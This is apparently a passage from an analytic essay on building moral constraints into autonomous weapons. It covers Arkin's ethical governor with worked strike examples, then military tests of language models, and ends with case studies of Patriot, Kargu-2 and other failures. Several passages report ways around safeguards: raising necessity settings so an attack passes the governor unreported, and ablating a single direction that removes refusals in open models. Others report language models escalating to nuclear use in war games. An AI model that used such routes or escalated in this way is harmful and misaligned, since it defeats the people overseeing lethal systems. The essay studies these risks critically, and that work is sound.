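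Whether the limits would bind a machine morally is a separate question. A soldier's duty not to shoot prisoners doesn't come from his training, so he would have it even if the training had failed. A machine that could understand why killing prisoners is wrong would have the same duty, regardless of its code. However, Kocarev and Koteska suggest that machines able to learn morality could in principle develop an ethics very different from the human one. That possibility is speculative, but it is a reason to keep the physical lock even on a machine that shows every sign of having a conscience.

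#### Refusing an order

Lin and colleagues describe a commander who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors detect many children through the walls. Its rules require it to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses. They ask whether the army should defer to the robot, which may have more information, or to the officer, whose order is legitimate as far as she knows. They also ask who would be responsible for what happens next, and whether human soldiers would start refusing more orders too.

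If the robot reports the children, the officer has new facts, and the duty of precaution may require her to withdraw the order herself, so the refusal is less rebellious than it sounds. To refuse in this way, the robot needs only a rule and a way to report why it stopped, not a conscience. The people who wrote the rule would share responsibility for its effects.

If the four men on the Afghan hilltop had been Taliban, a drone that wrongly refused to fire might have let them ambush the raiding party. An override would let the officer fire anyway and make clear that the decision was hers, but she could also use it to kill the children. One compromise is to let the machine refuse to fire but never fire without permission, and to record every override. A mistaken refusal could still get soldiers killed, though the machine would at least not add targets of its own.

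A self-aware machine might also refuse an order that breaks no rule, perhaps because the mission would destroy it or because it thinks the war is unjust. Human soldiers generally have to obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones, although some countries excuse conscientious objectors. An army would probably treat the machine's refusal as a malfunction and reset it. That would be reasonable if the machine felt and understood nothing, but if it were a full moral agent, resetting it would be more like drugging a soldier until he agreed to fight.

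Lin and colleagues excuse a robot with a slave morality because, unlike the Nazi soldiers who said they were only following orders, it can't choose to disobey. A robot that could choose its own goals would take over responsibility from its commander. An army therefore can't expect a machine that never disobeys to take the blame.

#### Building in obedience

A moral constraint forbids a machine from doing a few terrible things. Obedience is much broader, because an obedient machine has no goals except those somebody else gives it. This wrongs nobody if the machine isn't conscious, but if it is a person, its obedience seems like slavery, as the term "slave morality" suggests.

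Lin and colleagues discuss comparing the training of a military robot to the upbringing of a child whose military family raises it from infancy to be a soldier. People generally permit such an upbringing, which suggests that training a robot the same way may also be acceptable. One reply they consider is that the child can grow up to choose another career, however unlikely, whereas designers would have denied an obedient robot that choice. Lin and colleagues still prefer obedience for the foreseeable future, because a robot that set its own goals would be too dangerous. They leave open whether a robot would deserve moral consideration for choosing its own goals or only for having consciousness and emotions.

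Later philosophers have asked whether a machine's servitude is less objectionable if it enjoys serving. Steve Petersen argues that building a being that truly wants to serve need not wrong it, because it had no earlier plans for its designers to thwart and it gets what it wants. Adam Bales disagrees, arguing that designing a machine with moral status to be a willing servant violates its autonomy. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think that a machine with the moral status of a human should have enough self-respect to see its own life as valuable. One of their examples of a machine without that self-respect is a conscious space probe designed to be happy to die in the sun for a modest scientific gain.

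A conscious one-way attack drone would be much like that probe. Petersen's argument has some force for a robot butler that can enjoy its work for years, but it is harder to accept for a being designed to want only a mission that will kill it within the hour. The drone's willingness would also be poor evidence that the mission was good for it, since its engineers could have made it willing to do anything.

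None of this counts against moral constraints, since engineers could stop a conscious drone from attacking a surrendering driver without making it obedient in everything else. But armies want obedience as well as restraint, and they may not know whether a particular machine is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against building machines whose moral status is unclear, because people won't know how much to sacrifice for them. For example, an officer would have to decide whether to risk soldiers' lives to recover a damaged robot from in front of her lines.

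## How moral constraints are built into a weapon

The most detailed attempt to build moral constraints into an armed robot does not need the robot to be conscious. Between 2006 and 2009, Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech designed software to stop a robot from making unlawful attacks. The US Army paid for the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Hyman. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, calls the software an artificial "conscience". It works more like a checkpoint between the robot's plans and its weapons, and it is mostly operational morality.

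The ethical governor checks each attack that the robot's other software proposes. The ethical adaptor disables weapons after attacks that do more harm than expected. The responsibility advisor makes operators accept responsibility before a mission and handles any attempt to override the governor. Arkin also wanted the robot's ordinary behaviour to produce only lawful proposals, but he got no further than what he called "initial thoughts", which Briggs (2010) quotes in the course slides *Governing Lethal Behavior*. Arkin named the governor after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. Briggs compares the unfinished part to not shovelling in too much coal.

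### The rule for firing

Arkin's formal description starts with the set of everything the robot could do in response to what it senses, from turning left to launching a missile. Call this set P. Some of these responses are lethal, and they form a smaller set, L. Within L is a still smaller set, E, of lethal responses that satisfy every constraint taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The aim of the whole design fits on one line, where ρ is whatever the robot actually does:

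if ρ is in L, then ρ is in E.

If the robot's software proposes a lethal response outside E, the governor replaces it with the "null response", which means holding fire, or with another permitted action.

Arkin's definition of E, as Briggs quotes it, covers only situations that are "discernible" to the robot, so a robot that can't detect hospitals could bomb one and still meet the definition.

The robot represents each thing it detects as a pair: a category, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain the classification is. Before the mission, someone sets the minimum certainty for each category. The constraints come in two kinds. Prohibitions forbid an attack and come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Obligations require an attack and come only from the rules of engagement. The governor lets the robot fire only if

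- the certainty reaches the minimum;
- no prohibition applies;
- at least one obligation applies;
- some combination of weapon and aim keeps the expected civilian harm within a set limit.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that permission to fire, which most people would expect a robot to need, isn't enough. The robot must also be obligated to fire. If it fires only when its orders require it, every shot can be traced to an order and the person who wrote it. By default, "the system can't fire, period", as an interview published by Fondazione Bassetti describes it, and the system then checks for an obligation to fire.

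The protection this gives depends on how the commander words the duty. One obligation in the prototype was to engage enemy convoys. An order that broad gives the robot a duty to attack every convoy it finds in the area, and only the other three conditions can prevent an attack.

### The ethical governor, step by step

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe tests of the governor in a simulator called MissionLab. One scenario is based on the American military's decision in 2006 not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. A simulated drone finds enemy fighters in a cemetery inside a "kill zone", an area where its orders allow attacks. The team had set the drone's ordinary software to propose an attack on every enemy it recognised, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

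1. **Evidence.** The governor turns sensor data, mission orders and outside intelligence into short statements, such as "the target is in the kill zone" and "the target is near a cultural landmark". It works these out again each time the robot proposes an action.
2. **Constraint check.** The governor loads the active constraints. A long-term store holds the laws of war, and a short-term store holds the rules for this mission. One prohibition applies whenever the robot has properly identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Both statements are true here, so the check fails.
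3. **Proportionality search.** If the check had succeeded, the governor would have looked for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians.
4. **Permission or suppression.** A last component stands between the software and the weapons. In the cemetery it receives a message to suppress the attack, and the drone goes on with its mission. The governor also reports which constraint stopped the attack, so that a commander can see the reason.

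The algorithm also covers enemies who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. It reclassifies them as non-combatants and sends friendly troops a request to take them prisoner.

A weakness of step 2 is that missing information can lift a prohibition. The prohibition applies only if the statement about the landmark is true. If nobody has marked the cemetery on the map and the camera doesn't recognise it, the governor presumably treats the statement as false and doesn't apply the prohibition.

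Turning law into logic can also change what the law forbids. The prototype includes the rule that civilian hospitals may never be the object of attack, but the governor applies it to any bomb whose blast would damage a hospital. The treaty rule forbids only attacking the hospital itself, and accidental damage from an attack on something nearby is judged by proportionality. Arkin's version is more cautious than the treaty, which is probably right, but a programmer made that choice.

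The prototype uses a table to assess proportionality. A commander rates the military necessity of each target from 1 to 5. At level 1, the robot may attack only if it expects no collateral damage. Levels 2 to 4 each allow at least as much as the level below, and level 5 allows even high collateral damage. The team called these settings purely hypothetical. Whoever chooses the number beforehand makes most of the legal judgement of proportionality, and the table doesn't make that judgement any easier.

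In a second scenario, the drone finds a convoy between a hospital and an apartment building, with a taxi nearby. The governor rejects a release point at which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital and searches until it finds one that spares both buildings, though the people in the taxi may still die. The published algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if the first can't be used acceptably, so it would not have checked whether a missile would spare the taxi. The duty of precaution arguably requires that comparison, although in the team's invented figures the missile had only a 20 percent chance of stopping a convoy, compared with 90 percent for the bomb.

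In both scenarios, the simulator handled the hard part, which was identifying the people as fighters and the building as a hospital. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume accurate target recognition and that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. The demonstrations therefore test whether the rules give the intended answer once the facts are right, but not whether a robot over a real battlefield would get the facts right or how it would cope with an enemy who had learned its rules.

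### A strike blocked, then permitted

This example, with invented numbers, shows the order of the checks. A drone detects what its software classifies as a rocket launcher, with a certainty of 0.96, above the mission's minimum of 0.90. The launcher is inside the kill zone, and the drone's orders require it to attack launchers there. A clinic stands 120 metres north of the launcher, and two people are working at a roadside stall 35 metres to the south. The commander has set military necessity at 2, and at that level the designers allow at most 0.5 expected civilian deaths.

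The governor checks the drone's bomb first. The bomb has to land within 20 metres of the launcher to destroy it, and it damages buildings up to 200 metres away. Even the farthest landing point in that range is only 140 metres from the clinic. Every release point that would destroy the launcher therefore breaks the prohibition, so the governor blocks the bomb.

It then tries a missile, which damages buildings only within 40 metres, so the clinic is safe. If the missile hits the centre of the launcher, each person at the stall has a 30 percent chance of being killed. That makes 0.6 expected deaths, which is over the limit. If the missile lands 7 metres further north, it still destroys the launcher, but each person's chance of being killed falls to 10 percent.

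| Option | Prohibition | Expected civilian deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, best release point | Broken: clinic within range | Not calculated | Blocked |
| Missile at the centre | None broken | 2 × 0.30 = 0.6 | Blocked |
| Missile 7 metres north | None broken | 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 | Permitted |

If the commander had set the military necessity at 5, the governor would have allowed the missile at the centre, because the design permits harm to the people at the stall when the necessity is high enough. It would still have blocked the bomb, because a prohibition protects the clinic and no level of necessity lifts a prohibition.

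The calculation leaves out the chance that the target isn't a launcher. If the 0.96 is accurate, 4 in 100 such targets are something else. If each of those is a civilian lorry carrying three people, that adds 0.04 × 3 = 0.12 expected deaths to the 0.2 the governor counted. Arkin's design checks whether certainty about the target meets a threshold, then ignores the remaining doubt when weighing the harm.

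### The ethical adaptor

The governor acts before an attack, and the ethical adaptor acts afterwards by comparing the damage the robot expected with the damage it finds. The adaptor keeps a running score called guilt, though Arkin and colleagues say they don't mean the robot feels anything. The score works much like the "machine guilt" that the essay in The Gradient proposed, except that the adaptor's only response is to take weapons away from the robot.

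In the team's demonstration, a robot helicopter drops a guided bomb, expecting no harm to civilians. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects that a nearby building is badly damaged. The adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight, adds the results and scales the total by the importance of the mission:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The 2 is the number of civilians killed, which has a weight of 1. The next term, with a weight of 50, is for civilian deaths beyond what the target justified, counted here as a misjudgement of one level. The last term, with a weight of 25, is for excess damage to buildings. The 0.75 is the setting for a mission of medium importance. Any death on the robot's own side has an infinite weight and disables everything at once.

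A score of 57.75 is past the limit for the guided bombs, so the robot can't use them for the rest of the mission. It attacks a second target with missiles and kills more civilians than estimated, which raises its score to the maximum of 100. All its weapons shut down, but it can continue scouting. The score can't fall until people review the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

The team chose the weights arbitrarily, and the resulting score mostly reflects how wrong the robot's prediction was and only slightly how many people died. On a mission of medium importance, where the scaling factor is 0.75, a robot that kills 20 civilians, all within the limit for its target, adds 0.75 × 20 = 15 points. A robot that kills nobody but damages one building more than it should adds 0.75 × 25 = 18.75. This weighting makes sense for detecting a faulty robot, since bad predictions suggest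 that something is broken, but it makes less sense as a model of guilt. On a mission of high importance, the scaling factor drops to 0.5, so the robot can make more mistakes before it loses its weapons.

The adaptor also needs information about the results of an attack. In the demonstration, troops on the ground reported the deaths. A drone that can't receive messages, or one that destroys itself in the attack, would get no such information.

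### The responsibility advisor

The responsibility advisor is Arkin's answer to Sparrow's responsibility gap. Arkin and colleagues think the problem is solvable if people explicitly accept responsibility at each stage.

Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID number and the date of their last training. They choose a mission that a commander has already approved, then review each of the robot's obligations to fire, along with related cases from the news. They also review any prohibitions that have changed since their training. Finally, they type their name to accept responsibility. The robot is not allowed to learn new constraints during a mission, so the rules in force are the ones the operator has read.

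The team had built only part of the advisor when they tested it. An experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, the Taliban funeral and one based on a video of an American Apache helicopter crew. In the video, the crew shoots three insurgents planting a bomb, then is told to kill the one who is only wounded. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. The team left it to later experiments to test whether reading the rules would change anyone's behaviour. It may not, since people often click through software licence terms without reading them.

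A signature answers part of Sparrow's objection, because an operator who knowingly accepts the risks has less reason to call the blame unfair. But a junior officer may not be free to refuse, and an operator can't learn from the rules how often the robot mistakes a lorry for a launcher. The advisor's screens don't include the robot's error rates either.

### Could such a robot behave better than soldiers?

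Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* claims that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, though not that they would be perfect. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when unsure instead of shooting first. It doesn't get angry or panic. It can combine more information faster than a person, and its sensors may become better than human eyes. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

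Arkin bases the human side of the comparison on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq.

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
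| Said they had mistreated non-combatants | About 10% | About 10% |

Soldiers who were very angry were about twice as likely to report mistreating someone. This supports Arkin's point about emotion, and the figures are bad enough that an ideal soldier is the wrong standard for judging robots.

The survey figures don't show how often soldiers kill civilians unlawfully, however. Most of the questions were about attitudes, and the 10 percent covers needless damage to property and hitting or kicking people, which an armed drone would have little opportunity to do. More importantly, there is no matching figure for robots. Claiming that robots would do better requires error rates for both, and the survey gives at best a rough idea of the rate for soldiers.

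Arkin also lists reasons people kill civilians in war, among them revenge, looting, genocide, punishing a population and strategic usefulness. He rightly notes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but several of these motives belong to leaders more than to frightened soldiers. A government that wants to punish a population could write its robots' constraints to allow it, and the robots would be less likely than soldiers to refuse.

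Critics such as Noel Sharkey reply that Arkin has solved the easier problem. Checking a proposed attack against a list of rules is simple once civilians have been identified, but identifying them is hard. Suppose a robot on the hilltop in Afghanistan had orders to attack insurgents and had classified the four men as insurgents with a certainty of 0.92. With no protected site nearby, the governor would have let it fire. The push-ups that made Colonel Sullivan hesitate would affect the governor's decision only if someone had thought to include them as evidence.

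The critics are right about the state of the technology when Arkin was writing, and he largely agreed with them. He listed recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained, and said it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he estimated that the battlefield use of such technology was "likely a decade or two away". Recognition has improved a lot since then, but working out what four men on a hill intend to do is much harder than identifying a truck.

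The public may not accept military robots even if they behave more ethically than soldiers. In Arkin's own survey for the Army, 66 percent of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 56 percent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. Most respondents were men, typically in their twenties or thirties and well disposed towards robots, so the general public may well be more hostile.

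### Moral choices that no program can compute

A more abstract objection comes from mathematics. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) constructs a situation in which a robot has two options, one clearly better than the other, and proves that no algorithm can always find the better one. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever.

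A simplified version of their case, with different details, shows the connection. A computer in a crowded building is wired to a bomb that will go off if the computer's program ever finishes. A robot can read the program. It can destroy the computer, which would also kill a technician standing next to it, or leave the computer alone. If the program will finish, the robot should destroy the computer. If the program will run forever, destroying the computer would kill the technician for nothing. A robot that always chose correctly could tell whether any given program finishes.

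No checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose someone had written such a checker. An engineer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the engineer makes the program run forever when the checker predicts that it will finish, and stop when the checker predicts that it will run forever, the checker is wrong either way.

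The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on most attacks. A commander wants to know whether the bomb will go off in the next hour, and a fast enough computer can determine that by following the program for an hour's worth of steps. A weapon can also hold fire whenever it can't determine the best option. People may die as a result, but holding fire doesn't require solving the halting problem. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve the problem either, so it gives no reason to prefer a human soldier.

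The result matters more for inspectors because, by similar reasoning, no tool can determine for every possible control program whether it will ever order an unlawful attack. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially short ones written with the proof in mind. This is a good argument for keeping a moral constraint small and separate from the rest of the weapon's software.

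### Checking plans, blocking a few targets, or training on principles

Some later designs try to prove that a machine will keep to its constraints. In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin describes work on underwater robots at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Engineers write the robot's mission as a plan, and software checks the plan against the constraints before the robot leaves. The robot keeps checking during the mission. In tests, it had to complete a search while staying out of forbidden areas. British researchers have used formal verification, a family of mathematical methods for proving that a program behaves as specified, on software for an unmanned civilian aircraft. The software chooses the most ethical plan available, for example when the aircraft is low on fuel or another aircraft strays into its path.

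Such proofs are more reliable than a handful of simulations because they can cover every case in the model, but they don't show that the model matches the world. An engineer can prove that a robot will never enter an area its software classifies as forbidden, yet the robot can still enter a forbidden area if its navigation is wrong by a kilometre. Forbidden areas are also an easy case, because the robot only has to check its position against a map, while no one has defined surrender in a way that a robot could check as simply.

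Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a much smaller constraint in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons: The Moral Imperative for Minimally-Just Autonomy* (2018). Their weapon would only block attacks on a few plainly protected targets, such as a building marked with a red cross or people who are surrendering, without assessing which attacks are right. Engineers could add this constraint to a missile that a person aims, so it doesn't depend on making weapons more autonomous.

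Building a weapon that avoids protective emblems is more achievable than building Arkin's governor, because the weapon doesn't have to identify lawful targets. If it fails to notice a red cross, the result is no worse than with an ordinary missile, as long as people haven't become less careful because they rely on it. But most civilians carry no emblem, so the constraint wouldn't protect them. An enemy could also illegally paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks to shield them from attack.

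False alarms are a less obvious problem. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 hypothetical strikes would hit something protected, and that a detector catches 80 percent of those and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others. It would stop 16 of the 20 bad strikes but also about 20 lawful ones, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes. Crews who notice how often its refusals are wrong will want a way to turn it off.

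Language models allow a third approach, which is to train the system on principles instead of writing a rule for each case. Anthropic published an early version, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised answers, then train it further using another model's judgements of which of two answers better fits the principles. Anthropic developed the method for chatbots, but in theory a developer could use the laws of war as the principles.

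A model trained this way might recognize the significance of push-ups without anyone having listed them, which the governor can't do. However, engineers can read the governor's rule about cemeteries and check that it is active, while a language model has no separate constraint to inspect. Its restraint is a tendency spread through billions of numbers, and for now the only practical way to find out how strong it is is to test the model.

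### Tests of language models in military settings

Mavi and colleagues (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight leading language models requests that plainly violated the laws of war. Most of the models refused. Their explanations varied in quality, and a standard safety instruction generally improved them. The models did worse when the requests used technical language or asked for code, which is worrying because an engineer building a weapon would write that way. The test also doesn't show whether a model could recognise a crime in a blurred video that nobody has described in words, which is much harder than refusing an obviously criminal request.

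Jensen and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025) tested how seven models behave in a crisis by asking them for foreign policy advice in hundreds of scenarios. Some models recommended escalation far more readily than others. The advice also depended on the country, which would be a serious weakness in a moral constraint. It was often less aggressive for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

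In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and no model ever surrendered. Newer models have replaced the ones he used, and games in which national leaders threaten each other are very different from decisions about single targets. The models may also have treated the war as only a game, but that is not very reassuring, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will treat a real war as real.

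### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

Each of these tests covers a few kinds of situation, and their results are hard to compare. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme meant to help with this, called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) after the writer whose fictional robots obey three laws. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a task would be for an autonomous system, and how ready a particular system is to do it. It doesn't build weapons or the software that controls them.

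In 2024 DARPA announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company CoVar and the University of New South Wales, to develop software that generates many versions of a military scenario and makes them gradually harder. The easiest version might place the rocket launcher alone in a desert. Later versions could add the clinic, then the people at the stall, then a crew member who may or may not be raising his hands. Arkin's team showed that the governor gave the intended answer in a few scenarios. With thousands of variations, testers could find where it starts giving wrong answers.

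Someone still has to supply the right answers. That is feasible for the clinic, but conscientious commanders disagree about close cases of proportionality, and averaging their opinions would hide the disagreement. Officials might also trust a score more than they should. If they read that a weapon is "ready" for tasks up to a certain level of difficulty, they may forget that they can't control how difficult a battle will be.

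### Who can switch a constraint off?

Every constraint in Arkin's governor has a field that marks it as active or inactive, and the governor applies only the active ones. This is useful because the rules of engagement change from mission to mission, but it also means that a single database entry can determine whether a robot is constrained. Changing the long-term store, which holds the laws of war, requires permission from two people.

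During a mission, an operator can override the governor in either direction. Arkin and colleagues set out the possibilities:

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | No | Weapon can't fire |
| Don't fire | Yes | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Weapon can't fire |

One person can stop an attack immediately. Forcing an attack that the governor has blocked requires separate codes from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. They must first read and acknowledge each rule they are about to break, and the system then reports them to military lawyers and international authorities. From that moment, the robot counts as an extension of the people who overrode it, and they take full responsibility.

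If the override works exactly as the table describes, it could permit an attack that the operator meant to stop. The override reverses the governor's decision, which the governor keeps updating. Suppose an operator overrides a permitted attack because something looks wrong. A second later, the robot detects a child, and the governor switches to "don't fire". If the override is still on, it turns that refusal into permission. The requirement for two codes should prevent this, but only if engineers build "stop" and "force" as separate controls.

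Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the power to force an attack, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing." This design is better for preventing war crimes, but armies may not accept it, because they could lose a battle if the governor mistook a barracks for a hospital. Many people outside the army seem willing to accept some loss of control. In Arkin's survey, 59 percent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical.

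Even without the override, a commander can get an attack past the governor by raising the military necessity assigned to the target, lowering the minimum certainty required or enlarging the kill zone. None of these changes counts as an override, so none requires a second code or triggers a report to the lawyers.

Training offers no better protection against an owner who wants the constraint gone. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found, in 13 chat models that anyone can download, that removing one pattern from a model's internal activity stopped it from refusing most harmful requests and left its other abilities largely intact. A company can keep customers from doing this by running the model on its own computers, but a drone that has to work out of radio contact must carry the model on board, and the army that has the drone can take it apart.

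## Failures of weapons that had no self-awareness

Weapons with no self-awareness have already killed people nobody meant them to kill, although the original argument for moral constraints implies that armed machines become seriously dangerous when they become self-aware. Lin and colleagues treated well-known failures of semi-autonomous systems as a possible sign of trouble with more advanced ones, and as a reason to study robot ethics. Whether built-in ethics would have prevented such failures depends on what went wrong in each.

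### Patriot missiles, 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who worked with the system as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years, says the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where there are far more things to mistake for a missile.

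Patriot's main job during the invasion of Iraq was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot intercepted eight and probably the ninth. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many available worldwide, and the descending aircraft matched them.

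The battery also sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it hadn't loaded the code. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

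The computer classified the object, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to shoot it. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and fired in perceived self-defence.

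Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone had taken a second look. Hawley describes how this precaution failed when electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the missile on the final approach, but homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

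In this case the machine did much more on its own. It reported a missile, fired without a separate order, and steered towards the wrong object. The officer could have left the launchers on standby or aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't aborted it. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to.

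The main events are fairly well established, but the Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to determine exactly what caused such incidents. Its full report is classified.

### The South African gun, 2007

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. Anderson presents the accident as a failed field test of an autonomous military robot, but the official account is quite different.

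Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, described the accident to parliament as defence minister. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. In the gun's electric mode, the barrels move within safety boundaries stored in a computer. The crews were using manual mode, in which soldiers aim the barrels and clamp them in place. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others continued firing. When its crew started again, it swung all the way to the left, towards the other seven guns, and fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second.

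The first newspaper reports made the gun sound like a rogue robot. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "wildly swinging computerised" weapon that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. The army initially investigated a possible software fault, but a board of inquiry found that a mechanical connection in the gun's turning mechanism had broken. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that the board also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa.

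The board and the police both ruled out human negligence and software as causes. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) quotes a dissenter, Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company. He was sure there had been negligence because his information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, physical blocks that keep the gun from turning outside a set arc. He said the end-stops would also have cut the gun's electrical and hydraulic power.

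Nobody has shown that the machine made any decision. A part broke, and the gun turned while it was firing. Nobody could have stopped the burst once it began, but people could have inspected the pins or fitted the stops beforehand. Young's criticism is hard to assess because the military did not publish the full report. Years later, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, another defence minister told parliament that the head of the armed forces would tell her the findings personally if she asked.

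### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The Libyan case is famous as possibly the first time a drone hunted people without human control. In 2020, forces allied with Libya's Government of National Accord, which had Turkish military support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces near Tripoli. In its account of the fighting, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) mentioned the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge.

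ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a passage reporting that either unmanned combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. The passage also says the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

This evidence is much weaker than it first appears. The word "or" leaves open which weapons made the attacks, and "remotely engaged" suggests that people may have controlled them. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one. Aviation Week's *UN* traces the claim to a footnote citing a single confidential source. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel doesn't say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

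The war and the pandemic made it hard to visit the sites, so the panel worked mostly from a distance. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* doubts that anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals could show they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But STM's website described an autonomous mode in which AI identifies a target. The two statements are compatible only if a person still has to approve the attack.

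Nobody outside the operation knows what the machine decided or whether an operator could have stopped it. The case may show that an autonomous weapon was used against people, but it isn't evidence that one failed. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight, and the passage doesn't describe an attack on anyone protected.

### The Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, 2026

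In the Molniya strike of July 2026, a person reportedly chose the petrol station and the drone's software selected an object there, though the account of the software's role still depends on Ukrainian officials. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it back after launch.

A moral constraint against attacking near civilians would have worked only if the drone could recognise people and its makers had wanted such a rule. The drone also hit an apartment building before it reached its target, and no rule about choosing targets prevents a crash. A fuse that armed the warhead only near its target, or a decision not to fly the drone over a residential area, might have done more for the people sheltering below.

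### Sorting the causes

The Libyan case can't be classified because its facts are too uncertain. The other three cases each had several causes, and a moral rule in software could not address most of them.

| Cause | Where it appears | Would a rule about lawful attacks have helped? | What would probably have helped more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Both Patriot cases | No, because the rule would have received the wrong facts | Narrower criteria, working IFF, shared radar data |
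| Mechanical or software fault | The gun, the Tornado's IFF, the Molniya's crash | No | Inspection, warning lights, physical stops |
| Too much trust in the machine | Both Patriot cases | No, and it might have increased the trust | Practice with false alarms |
| Use outside the intended conditions | Patriot | Only if it limited where and when the system could fire | Safe routes for aircraft, limits on automatic mode |
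| Speed | Both Patriot cases, the gun | Perhaps, if it required a delay | More warning time, physical stops |

#### Misidentification

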